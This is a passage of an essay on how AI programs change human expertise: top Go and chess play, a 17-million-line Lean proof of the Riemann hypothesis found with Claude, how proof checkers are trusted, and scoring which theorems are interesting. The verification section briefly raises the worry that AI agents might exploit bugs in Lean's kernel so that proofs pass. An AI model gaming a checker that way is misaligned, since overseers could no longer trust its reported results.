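More novelty in play did not always bring more variety. *Standing on the Shoulders of AI*, an analysis of 69,974 professional games from 2003 to 2021, reports that players changed their standard opening patterns but concentrated on a narrower range of moves. Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, complains in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art." The same article reports that over a third of top players' moves replicate a program's recommendations. That figure is weak evidence of copying, because professionals matched KataGo about 40 percent of the time in Shin and colleagues' data, which covers mostly years before the programs existed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes stronger evidence, a steep rise in agreement between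 human and program moves since 2017.

Over a longer period the change looks modest. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined 118,348 games played since 1600. The mix of first and second moves changed unusually fast around 2018, and then the pace fell back to its earlier level. The measure compares each period with the one before it, so the slowdown does not mean that players returned to their old habits. But Beheim also mapped the first 50 moves of games by similarity and found no new families of openings after AlphaGo. The experiments of Japanese professionals in the 1930s had changed opening play more. Players seem to have learned to choose better within families they already knew.

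Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied play beyond the opening in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*. They divided each board into groups of stones and contested areas, added a stone at a random point, and recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would own each part changed. After many repetitions, they linked parts whose forecasts changed together, with stronger links for parts close to each other. They measured tension as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these links, which is high when many parts of the board depend strongly on one another.

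Tension in professional games was fairly flat from 1980 to 2007, began rising around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed above its pre-2008 level. General improvement is unlikely to explain the rise, because tension is lower among higher-ranked players and highest among beginners, whose games are full of cramped local fights. Modern professionals' games resemble those of strong programs in tension and in two simpler measures, the distance between successive moves and the number of captured stones.

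Cerioli and colleagues attribute the whole trend to learning from machines, and suggest that the early rise came from programs such as Crazy Stone. That suggestion is doubtful because professionals had little to learn from Crazy Stone. Bilalić and colleagues put its rating at about 2,000, compared with almost 4,000 for the best human. If something else started the trend, it may also have caused some of the later rise.

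### Smaller effects in chess and shogi

Chess players have had neural-network programs since the late 2010s, but the best players show no comparable jump. Bilalić and colleagues compared more than 11.6 million moves, played between 1985 and 2021, with the choices of the chess program Stockfish. The moves came from games involving each year's top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 players over 65. The top players improved gradually as programs got stronger, with no visible change when programs like AlphaZero arrived. This correlation doesn't show that the programs caused the improvement, because any two things that rise over four decades will correlate. Juniors improved abruptly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were spreading.

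Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero in 2019 and began sacrificing material more readily for long-term advantages. He went unbeaten in 125 elite games between 2018 and 2020. Yet his moves in 2018 and 2019 were no more accurate than at his peak in 2012 and 2013.

The most likely explanation is that chess players had already had access to superhuman programs for over a decade. The best programs passed the best humans in the mid-2000s, and Bilalić and colleagues estimate that neural-network programs improved on them by fewer than 30 rating points. In Go, by contrast, the strongest program went from far below the best professionals to far above them within a few years. The chess study may also have missed some learning because it leaves out the first ten moves of every game, where players make the most use of what they have prepared with a computer.

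Win rates can show which players benefit from programs but not whether everyone has improved, because every win is another player's loss. *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* finds that AI narrowed the gap in innate ability among professional shogi (Japanese chess) players of the same age.

How much ordinary players learn from a program depends largely on how they use it. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, followed 52,000 people on an online chess platform. Players who asked for AI feedback on games that had gone badly did better afterwards, while feedback on games that had gone well made later play worse. But most people asked for feedback far more often after successes. Stronger players also asked for it more often than weaker ones, so access to the same program may not help everyone equally.

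### Playing the move and knowing why

A player can learn to find a program's moves without being able to explain them. In one puzzle from the AlphaZero experiment, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a more advanced square, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The extra move, which looks wasted, draws the pawn forward and weakens the shelter around Black's king. White can then give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

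Any strong player who sees the continuation can follow that explanation, but the general idea is harder to grasp. AlphaZero's network places this position under the same concept as another, in which White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not clear exactly what the two have in common. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, and called one of the ideas useful but "not natural". He may have acquired a feel for the concept that neither he nor the researchers could put into words. Human experts have plenty of knowledge like this. For example, a Go professional's sense of good shape is also hard to state as a rule.

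The internal workings of strong programs may make such explanations hard to extract. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers, which matter more for its strength. This shows that the deeper layers do not store human concepts in an easily readable form, but it does not show that people could never understand those layers.

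*AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that newer models can justify their actions in English, and suggests that this could speed up human learning. But a fluent justification may not describe what led the model to its move. Researchers could test whether explanations help people learn by repeating the grandmaster experiment with two groups, giving one AlphaZero's continuations alone and the other the same continuations with a written explanation.

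### The distance that remains

Even after years of study, the best human players are still far weaker than the programs. Bilalić and colleagues put Carlsen's chess rating at 2,851 and Stockfish's at more than 3,550. By the standard rating formula, Carlsen could expect to score just under two points in 100 games, counting a draw as half a point. Beheim reports that no human Go player has exceeded a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without human games, reached 5,185. A player rated 3,900 could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it.

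Part of this lead comes from calculation and would remain even if people learned every idea the programs use. Deep Blue examined 200 million moves a second, and a player who understood the general principles of chess perfectly well would still miss things that it found. Data from Go also suggest that calculation matters. Cerioli and colleagues found that in balanced positions, human error rates climb steadily through the late middlegame as unresolved fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals have learned to enter the complicated positions in which programs excel, but they still play them worse than the programs do.

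## Verified proofs that no one can read

A grandmaster who can't explain a program's moves can still see that it won the game. Similarly, a computer can confirm that every step of a proof is correct even if nobody can follow the argument. Mathematicians have disagreed since the 1970s about how much such a confirmation is worth, and in November 2026 they received one for the most famous open problem in their field.

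### Computer proofs before AI

The four-color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions never match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that the smallest map needing five colors, if there were one, would contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to confirm that any five-color map with one of these arrangements could be shrunk to a smaller map that also needed five colors. This means there can be no smallest map needing five colors, so no map needs five.

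Nobody could check the computer's part of the four-color proof by hand. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, connects this difficulty with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that a proof must be surveyable. A surveyable proof may be long and hard, but people can work through it and recognize when someone has reproduced it. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-color proof convinced mathematicians without being surveyable. To call it a proof, they had to accept that a theorem can rest partly on an experiment, in this case running a computer and trusting the output. He imagined Martian mathematicians who so revere a genius named Simon that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Citing a computer has the same logical form, although people have better grounds for trusting computers.

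Long human proofs also depend on trust. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalog of the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills well over 10,000 journal pages. Hardly anyone has read all of them, but each part was understood by at least one person.

The referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture could not reach even that standard. Kepler had proposed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. In 1998 Hales submitted a proof consisting of about 250 pages of text and a lot of computer code and data. After several years of work, a panel of 12 referees reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct. They had found no serious error but had run out of energy to check the rest. Hales then led a project to write the whole argument in a form a computer could check step by step, and his team finished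 in 2014.

The longest of these older proofs concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 that satisfy a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that it is possible to divide the numbers from 1 to 7,824 into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple, but impossible once 7,825 is included. The full record of the computer's search takes up 200 terabytes. It establishes that the limit is 7,825 but does not show why.

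In all three examples, people devised the strategy and left an enormous number of routine cases to the computer, so the parts nobody read probably contained few ideas. But the unread parts of an AI-generated proof may contain ideas that no person has had.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis as a claim that prime numbers never stray far from their expected distribution. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and li(x) the estimate that a standard formula gives. The hypothesis is equivalent to this bound:

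|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π, for every x from 2,657 up.

(On the right, π is the number 3.14159….) There are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion, and the formula overestimates the count by 38,263. The bound allows an error of about 1.1 million at one trillion. Bernhard Riemann stated the conjecture in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros determine how large the errors can get. He proposed that all the zeros that matter lie on one vertical line.

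On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Its 17 million lines are probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) estimates that reading it at an ordinary pace, without stopping to think, would take more than 13 working years.

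Alpöge's announcement gave the length of a written explanation as more than 250,000 pages, and news outlets repeated the figure, including TechSpot in *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). Three days later Alpöge apologized and said the figure had been a joke (Imperatrice, *« C'était une blague »*, 2026). He also admitted that the code was full of garbage, though this does not affect its correctness. By then Marcus (2026) had cited the page count in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, while questioning whether the result was technically innovative. Even a true page count would have been weak evidence of the quality of the ideas, since it would have measured only the length of a first draft.

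### What the checker guarantees

Lean checks proofs with a fairly small program called a kernel, which accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic and a few axioms. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) what else people need to establish before trusting a Lean proof written by an AI.

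People have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem stating that, for natural numbers a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. It looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone also has to compile the code, which can be difficult. When Anthropic sent Buzzard 13 million lines of code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores. The remaining questions are whether the code proves the exact formal statement and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

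The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions the day after the announcement and certified the proof as correct. The formal statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Experts had vetted it long before, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement, and several kernels accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that an independent kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on, and that these use only Lean's three standard axioms. In Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the same kernel finished its check in less than 28 minutes.

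Kernel bugs were a reasonable worry, because AI agents had found several earlier in 2026. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes a new kernel, con-leche, with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and its consistency proof, supervised by the programmer Joachim Breitner. Claude also helped find the Riemann proof, but the certification does not depend on Claude's work alone, because Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof and other programmers' kernels also accepted the Riemann proof. For the certification to be wrong, all of these programs would have to fail on the same proof. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless asked to.

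The Riemann hypothesis is therefore true, and the proof is correct. People had to judge only a short statement in familiar terms, and machines could check the rest. This works less well when the statement is long. Buzzard describes an AI proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and he had not met anyone who had carefully checked the hardest ones.

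### Knowing that and knowing why

A few days after the certification, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," in a remark that McBurnett (2026) quotes in *After the heroes*. Mathematicians did already know the outline of the argument. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), describes it in roughly these steps:

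1. The proof shows that certain sums over prime numbers stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. This holds throughout ranges that start at an arbitrarily large number Y and run to Y^(3/2).
2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would make the sums break this limit somewhere, so no zero lies there.
3. Zeros come in mirror pairs on either side of the line, so none lies to the left either.

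Number theorists understand the last two steps well. The difficult part is the limit, which the proof derives by chaining about √x theta lifts, a known method for turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For an x of one trillion, that would be about a million lifts in a row. Buzzard's remark fits this step best, because people can see how the hypothesis follows from the limit but do not yet have a reason for the limit that they can grasp.

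Others began shortening and explaining the proof almost immediately. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a much shorter Lean version. Rubinstein puts its length at 76,000 lines and McBurnett at about 300,000, though they may be counting different things. By either count, more than 98 percent of the original was unnecessary for proving the theorem.

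The explanations in ordinary mathematical language were less complete. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hard step to 13 hypotheses and proves none of them outright. In his 73-page account, Jimmie Adriazola lists the steps he takes on trust. A Google employee used Gemini to produce a 43-page version, but no mathematician had reviewed it when Lausson (2026) reported on it in *De 17 millions de lignes de code à 43 pages*. Lean checked only the formal proof, which nobody can read, so any of these readable versions may contain mistakes.

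A readable proof can also be wrong, so people who choose between proofs by how well they can follow them may favor the wrong one. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a colleague posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which was written entirely by a human and was easier to follow than the proof Alpöge announced. About 90 people and their AI agents translated the draft into Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

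### A counterexample that anyone can check

Some AI discoveries are easy to verify from the start. In July 2026, Alpöge announced that Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939.

The conjecture concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One example is (x, y) → (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from its rates of change, is 1 everywhere. Another rule of the same kind, (u, v) → (u − v², v), reverses it. According to the conjecture, every rule whose Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can be reversed by another rule of this kind.

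Fable's counterexample shows that this is false for lists of three or more numbers. A skeptic can confirm that the determinant is constant and check that two different lists produce the same result. No formula can undo such a rule, because it would have to turn one output back into two inputs.

The mathematician Terence Tao worked through the example in public the same month, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. He noted that it was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute-force search. The example must therefore have some structure that made it possible to find, and confirming that it works does not reveal that structure. So even a short result that anyone can check may need digestion, which means explaining, shortening and absorbing it until other mathematicians can use it. But mathematicians could start digesting this one right away, without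 first having to find the argument among millions of lines of code.

### From proof to textbook

Tao (2026) argues in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay from August, that solving a problem takes five stages. Mathematicians used to mention only the discovery of a proof as their goal, because the other stages tended to follow. The Riemann proof has moved through them at very uneven speed:

| Stage | What has to happen | The Riemann proof in early December 2026 |
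|---|---|---|
| Generation | Someone finds a proof | Complete |
| Verification | Someone establishes that it is correct | Complete within a day |
| Exposition | Someone explains it clearly | Drafts with gaps or without expert review |
| Acceptance | Other mathematicians digest it and use it in their own work | Accepted as true, but mostly undigested |
| Absorption | It becomes part of the standard theory, in its most natural form | Still to come |

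Tao considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. In it, a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof", and people connect it to neighboring results and teach it to students. He warns that mathematics is moving from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance, with a backlog at every later stage. As an invented example, suppose machines produce 1,000 verified proofs a year, and mathematicians can explain 200 of them clearly and absorb 20. After five years, 4,000 proofs would have no clear explanation and another 900 would be explained but not yet absorbed, and faster machines would only add to this backlog.

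AI can help explain proofs, although Tao says its record so far is mixed. Models often give too much detail on trivial steps and too little on new ones. He also warns that polished machine-written text can make hard and easy steps look the same. When people write up a proof, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows the reader where the difficulty lies.

Tao proposes that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would consider a proof that no human can explain incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. This rule is a sensible way to protect referees from having too many proofs to review, but it would be a bad way to decide which proofs to keep. A human arbiter who applied it on November 20 would have thrown away the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

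It is less clear how much a backlog would slow down the machines themselves. Tao points out that AI learned from theories that people had spent centuries digesting, which suggests that undigested results would be harder to build on. But McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom extended the new method to a related hypothesis for whole families of number fields, although the result still depends on three published theorems. A machine-assisted search can apparently build on a proof before people understand it, and an arbiter who required people to digest each result before the next step would have delayed this extension.

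### Whether an unreadable proof is worth having

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible, shareable and a source of insight, and that the AI proofs have not met this standard. In their view, proofs are special because they give people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. A trained mathematician can, in principle, check every step alone, but only if they can understand the steps. Philosophers usually treat formal proofs as the ideal and ordinary proofs as sketches of them, but De Toffoli and Duede suggest that mathematicians may now want a different ideal. According to Cutts, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had taken a similar position a year earlier, saying he would not count a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof.

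Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check, and Cutts notes that the kernel is a relatively simple program that people can read. This weakens the point about taking someone's word. A number theorist who reruns the check relies less on other people than when citing a theorem from an unfamiliar field, which De Toffoli and Duede admit mathematicians do all the time. But the number theorist still learns only that the theorem is true.

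Knowing that much is already useful. Yates points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all of these now hold without the "if". In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its reliability depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. A later refinement of his result guarantees that a composite number n fails the test for at least one trial value below 2(ln n)². For a 300-digit number, that means fewer than a million values. The guarantee is now unconditional, and people can use it without understanding Alpöge's proof.

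However, this benefit is easy to overstate, because nearly all number theorists already believed the hypothesis and programmers were happy to use prime tests with a tiny chance of error. The proof removed a condition from many theorems without changing many people's expectations. A bare answer is more valuable when it is unexpected. The Jacobian counterexample, for instance, should stop mathematicians from trying to prove the conjecture for lists of three numbers, even if they don't understand where the example came from.

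What De Toffoli and Duede find missing is valuable. Enayat recalls a thought experiment by the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. Mathematicians could stop proving things if they wanted only the truth, but they often look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true, because a proof can contain a method that works elsewhere or reveal a connection between two fields. PYTHIAGORA would provide no such methods or connections. Alpöge's 17 million lines may contain many, but mathematicians have to extract them.

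So "empty" is too strong, and it was applied to a proof that people had barely begun to study. Whether they can learn from it depends partly on how well others explain it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's observation that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. This is some reason for optimism, because specialists will recognize many of the ingredients. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson nevertheless expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

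### How AI proofs differ from Euclid's

Length may not be the only obstacle, because AI models also seem to arrange proofs differently from people. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked three models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* using only the definitions, Euclid's basic assumptions and earlier propositions. They then compared the citations in each proof with those in Thomas Heath's English translation.

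The overlap between two proofs is the number of items that both cite divided by the number that at least one cites. For example, if Heath cites A, B and C, and a model cites B, C, D, E and F, they share two items out of six, for an overlap of 0.33. If the model tries again and cites B, C, D, E and G, its two attempts share four out of six, or 0.67. The actual averages were close to these, at about 0.37 between Claude Opus 4.6 and Heath, and 0.68 between repeated runs of the model.

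About 40 percent of the model's citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13 percent of Heath's. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up". For one proposition about proportions, Heath's proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction from three earlier theorems. The AI proof verifies the claim directly from the definition of proportion, without citing anything that Heath cites. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference.

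The headline comparison exaggerates the gap between people and machines. The 0.68 figure measures how consistent one model's proofs are with each other, and the study has only one human text, so it has no comparable figure for two human authors. Heath also leaves many obvious definitions and assumptions uncited. The researchers classified about 68 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's proofs as following Heath's reasoning at a different level of detail. Only about 27 percent took another route, compared with 7 percent for the newer Claude Fable 5.1. The researchers plausibly suggest that the AI style makes proofs harder to read, but they did not test this on readers.

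If the habit carries over to research, it could hide useful ideas. An established theorem lets others find and reuse a piece of reasoning. When a proof rebuilds that reasoning from the basics, readers have more trouble seeing which part is worth reusing.

### Old questions and new ideas

People immediately recognized the importance of the Riemann proof and the Jacobian counterexample because people had asked the questions, as with Erdős's conjecture about distances. They could know that a correct proof would be important without understanding Alpöge's proof or even opening the files. The case is good evidence that people will accept an answer they can't follow when they chose the question and trust the check, but it doesn't show that they would see the value of a theorem that answers a question nobody had asked.

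The ideas inside a proof don't have this advantage. Lean's kernel treats all of the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results the same, so an expert has to notice which contain a major new method and which are bookkeeping. Alpöge singled out the length of the chain of theta lifts, which Claude had suggested, as something that would astonish other mathematicians. He mentioned tens of similar moments, though his list can't include ideas whose value he missed. His examples suggest that experts can sometimes see the value of a machine's idea before they fully understand the proof, at least when the idea resembles something they have thought about for years.

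Sernau and colleagues kept what they needed to reach the theorem, so in shortening the proof they could also have deleted a result that would help with some other problem. There is no sign that this has happened, and dozens of people have compiled the long version, so anyone who suspects a loss can check it. But if an open-ended search kept only the shortest proof of each theorem, nobody could recover a useful intermediate result once it was discarded.

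Mathematicians can make use of ideas from a proof that few people have read. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored the argument, which had a gap. Niels Henrik Abel proved the theorem in six pages in 1824. By then Augustin-Louis Cauchy had generalized Ruffini's results on permutations, the ways of rearranging a set of objects, and that work helped start the theory of groups. Researchers could check whether something similar happens with the Riemann proof by tracking which of its intermediate results mathematicians later use on other problems, including results that the shortened version left out.

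## Judging questions and definitions that a machine chose

A program that picks its own questions or makes up its own definitions can prove a theorem that nobody was looking for. This differs from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have long wanted. Someone has to decide whether the new theorem is worth keeping, and checking the proof in Lean does not help, because it shows only that the proof is correct.

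### What mathematicians looked at first

People rely heavily on knowing the question, as a release by OpenAI shows. On October 6, 2026, about six weeks before the Riemann proof, the company released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9 percent. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 of 719 manuscripts, or 42 percent, had their main result formalized in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share of results with formal proofs at about a third. Within days OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

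Nobody could read 722 papers in a week, so people had to choose where to look. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis got the most attention. The zeros that matter all lie in a vertical strip, and the full Riemann hypothesis says that they lie on the line down its middle. The model proved that none lies in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers, as saying that for a human "it would be an instant Fields Medal". In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł explains that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from this weaker one. Less than two weeks after the release, Radziwiłł, Alexander Dunn and other number theorists were working out how the proof fit together. It relied in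 part on methods that Radziwiłł and Dunn had pioneered.

Other mathematicians looked first at the problems they knew. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Xiaolei Wu describes opening the group theory section and recognizing almost every major open problem in the field. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) picked out several results in theoretical computer science. One of them answered a question about quantum computers that he and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts had expected.

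Judging the ideas inside the proofs was slower. Scientific American, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), expected mathematicians to need months to tell important new ideas from mash-ups of existing techniques. But some experts noticed individual ideas almost immediately. Roman Sauer found one of his own favorite constructions in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years toward the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. On the first night, she saw that the model's proof relied on a newly invented code, a scheme for writing information redundantly, and called it "some alien craziness". She thought a more natural code might also lead to a proof. Nobody knows yet whether the model's code will be useful for anything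 else.

Bad writing hindered even a reader who already cared about the problem. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found one of his favorite problems on the list and tried to read the solution. He told her that, as a journal editor, he would have put the paper "straight into the bin". Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it described at least one high-profile result as a serious hallucination. She does not name the result, so readers cannot check whether the model was right.

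Wu noticed that some people had begun to claim that the solved problems in their own fields were not so important. They may have honestly reconsidered, or they may have been coping. Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems, wrote of open problems in general that "the value they have is the value we have given them." That is true of their value as goals and measures of progress. But the quasi-Riemann hypothesis also has consequences for the primes that do not depend on how long people have wanted a proof. A theorem that nobody asked for could have consequences too, but people would have no reason to look for them.

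No result from the release is yet known to have been overlooked by everyone in October and valued later. Two months is too short to expect one, since van Raan's sleeping beauties went almost unnoticed for five to ten years. The release is also a limited test because people had posed all 4,000 problems. Nicholas Williams pointed out in the same collection of reactions that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be.

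### Programs that choose their own questions

Programs have been making up concepts and conjectures since the 1970s, when Douglas Lenat wrote AM, which used rules of thumb to decide which ones to pursue. Graffiti and HR followed in later decades. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) notes that such programs often needed hundreds of hand-written rules, which made them hard to extend.

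Most newer systems use a single criterion instead. Gangloff's study of what makes a theorem interesting lists several examples. Some systems favor statements that they can only just prove. Others use critic agents to judge statements, as does Moonshine, a 2026 research agent built around generating conjectures. Patel and colleagues (2026) look for theorems whose proofs are long compared with their statements. By that ratio, the result about Pythagorean triples, which has a 200-terabyte proof, would outrank nearly every other theorem. In 2025 George Tsoukalas and colleagues had a program search for a measure of interestingness, but they still scored each candidate measure by a single criterion, the concepts it led to.

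Generating a new kind of concept may be harder than scoring one. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, observes that FunSearch and similar systems look for the best object of a kind that people have already specified. Alan Turing, by contrast, had to see that a clerk mechanically following a rulebook could be treated as a mathematical object. Gangloff suspects that today's models cannot take such a step, however long they run, based on the pattern of their successes so far. Moshkovitz's observation is some evidence against this, since the model did invent an unfamiliar object. But it did so to settle a conjecture that a person had stated, so whether models can take a step like Turing's remains open.

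### What mathematicians single out

In a study of interestingness, Gangloff tries to learn a criterion from choices that mathematicians have already made, rather than choosing one in advance. The main data come from Mathlib, a Lean library whose contributors list the main results at the top of each file. These lists contain 3,205 theorems. Some theorems appear on one of four curated lists, such as a list of 100 famous theorems, and 1,684 have a name in the library's notes, such as "Fermat's little theorem". A theorem counts as singled out if it belongs to any of these three groups, which overlap very little.

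Gangloff then computed features of each theorem that are available as soon as someone has proved it. These include the length of the statement and the proof, the number of layers of earlier results the theorem rests on, and the range of subfields the proof draws on. A statistical model weighted each feature and added the weighted values into a score.

Each test of a score compares two theorems from the same subfield, one that people singled out and one that they did not. The table shows how often the singled-out theorem gets the higher score. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

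| Basis for the ranking | Marked as main results | On curated lists | Given a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Layers of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All features known at proof time | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Model judge shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and model judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

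The combined features beat each criterion used alone, including the ratio that Patel and colleagues use. They also beat the model judge, but that comparison is unfair because the judge was given only the statement. When Gangloff gave it the proof too, it matched the combined features on marked and named theorems and beat them on curated lists, where it benefited from having learned which results people teach and survey. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, a small model from 2024, so a current one might do better. Adding later use to the other features made practically no difference, which suggests that what people value in a theorem is largely visible before anyone has used it.

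These scores are less impressive when the aim is to find a few good theorems among many. Suppose a subfield has 1,000 theorems and people have marked 20 of them. With a score of 0.783, a marked theorem would on average rank below about 210 of the 980 unmarked ones.

Gangloff also tested whether different groups share a taste by fitting one set of weights to all three kinds of choice at once. On marked theorems, these shared weights score 0.758, compared with 0.783 for weights fitted to marked theorems alone. Guessing would score 0.5, so the shared weights keep 91 percent of the improvement over guessing (0.258 of 0.283). They keep 99 percent for curated lists and 98 percent for named theorems. Separate weights for each subfield, such as algebra or probability, predicted no better than common ones. Individual authors have small but stable differences in taste.

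The shared taste favors theorems that have long, deep proofs drawing on several subfields and that differ from earlier results in the library. It disfavors theorems whose statements a general language model assigns a low probability. This could disadvantage machine discoveries stated in unfamiliar terms, although Gangloff did not test any. The weights transfer only in part to other libraries. In the Metamath library, they predict the list of famous theorems almost as well as weights fitted to that library. But they tend to rank elementary named laws, such as the commutative law, below other results, scoring 0.416, which is worse than guessing.

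The signal is weaker outside formal libraries. Gangloff tried to predict which results from 20,144 ordinary research papers appeared in the papers' introductions. The model judge scored 0.669, and predictions based on features of the proofs scored 0.626. The judge did slightly better on papers posted after its release, so it was not just relying on memorization of famous papers.

Choosing between close variants is harder still, and a program exploring on its own would produce many of them. Gangloff had a language model write duller versions of 1,467 theorems, for example by weakening them or restricting them to a special case. People had written the surrounding text with the real theorem in mind. When the features excluded that text, ranking by them put the original ahead of its variants in only 33 percent of groups, compared with 21 percent for random choice.

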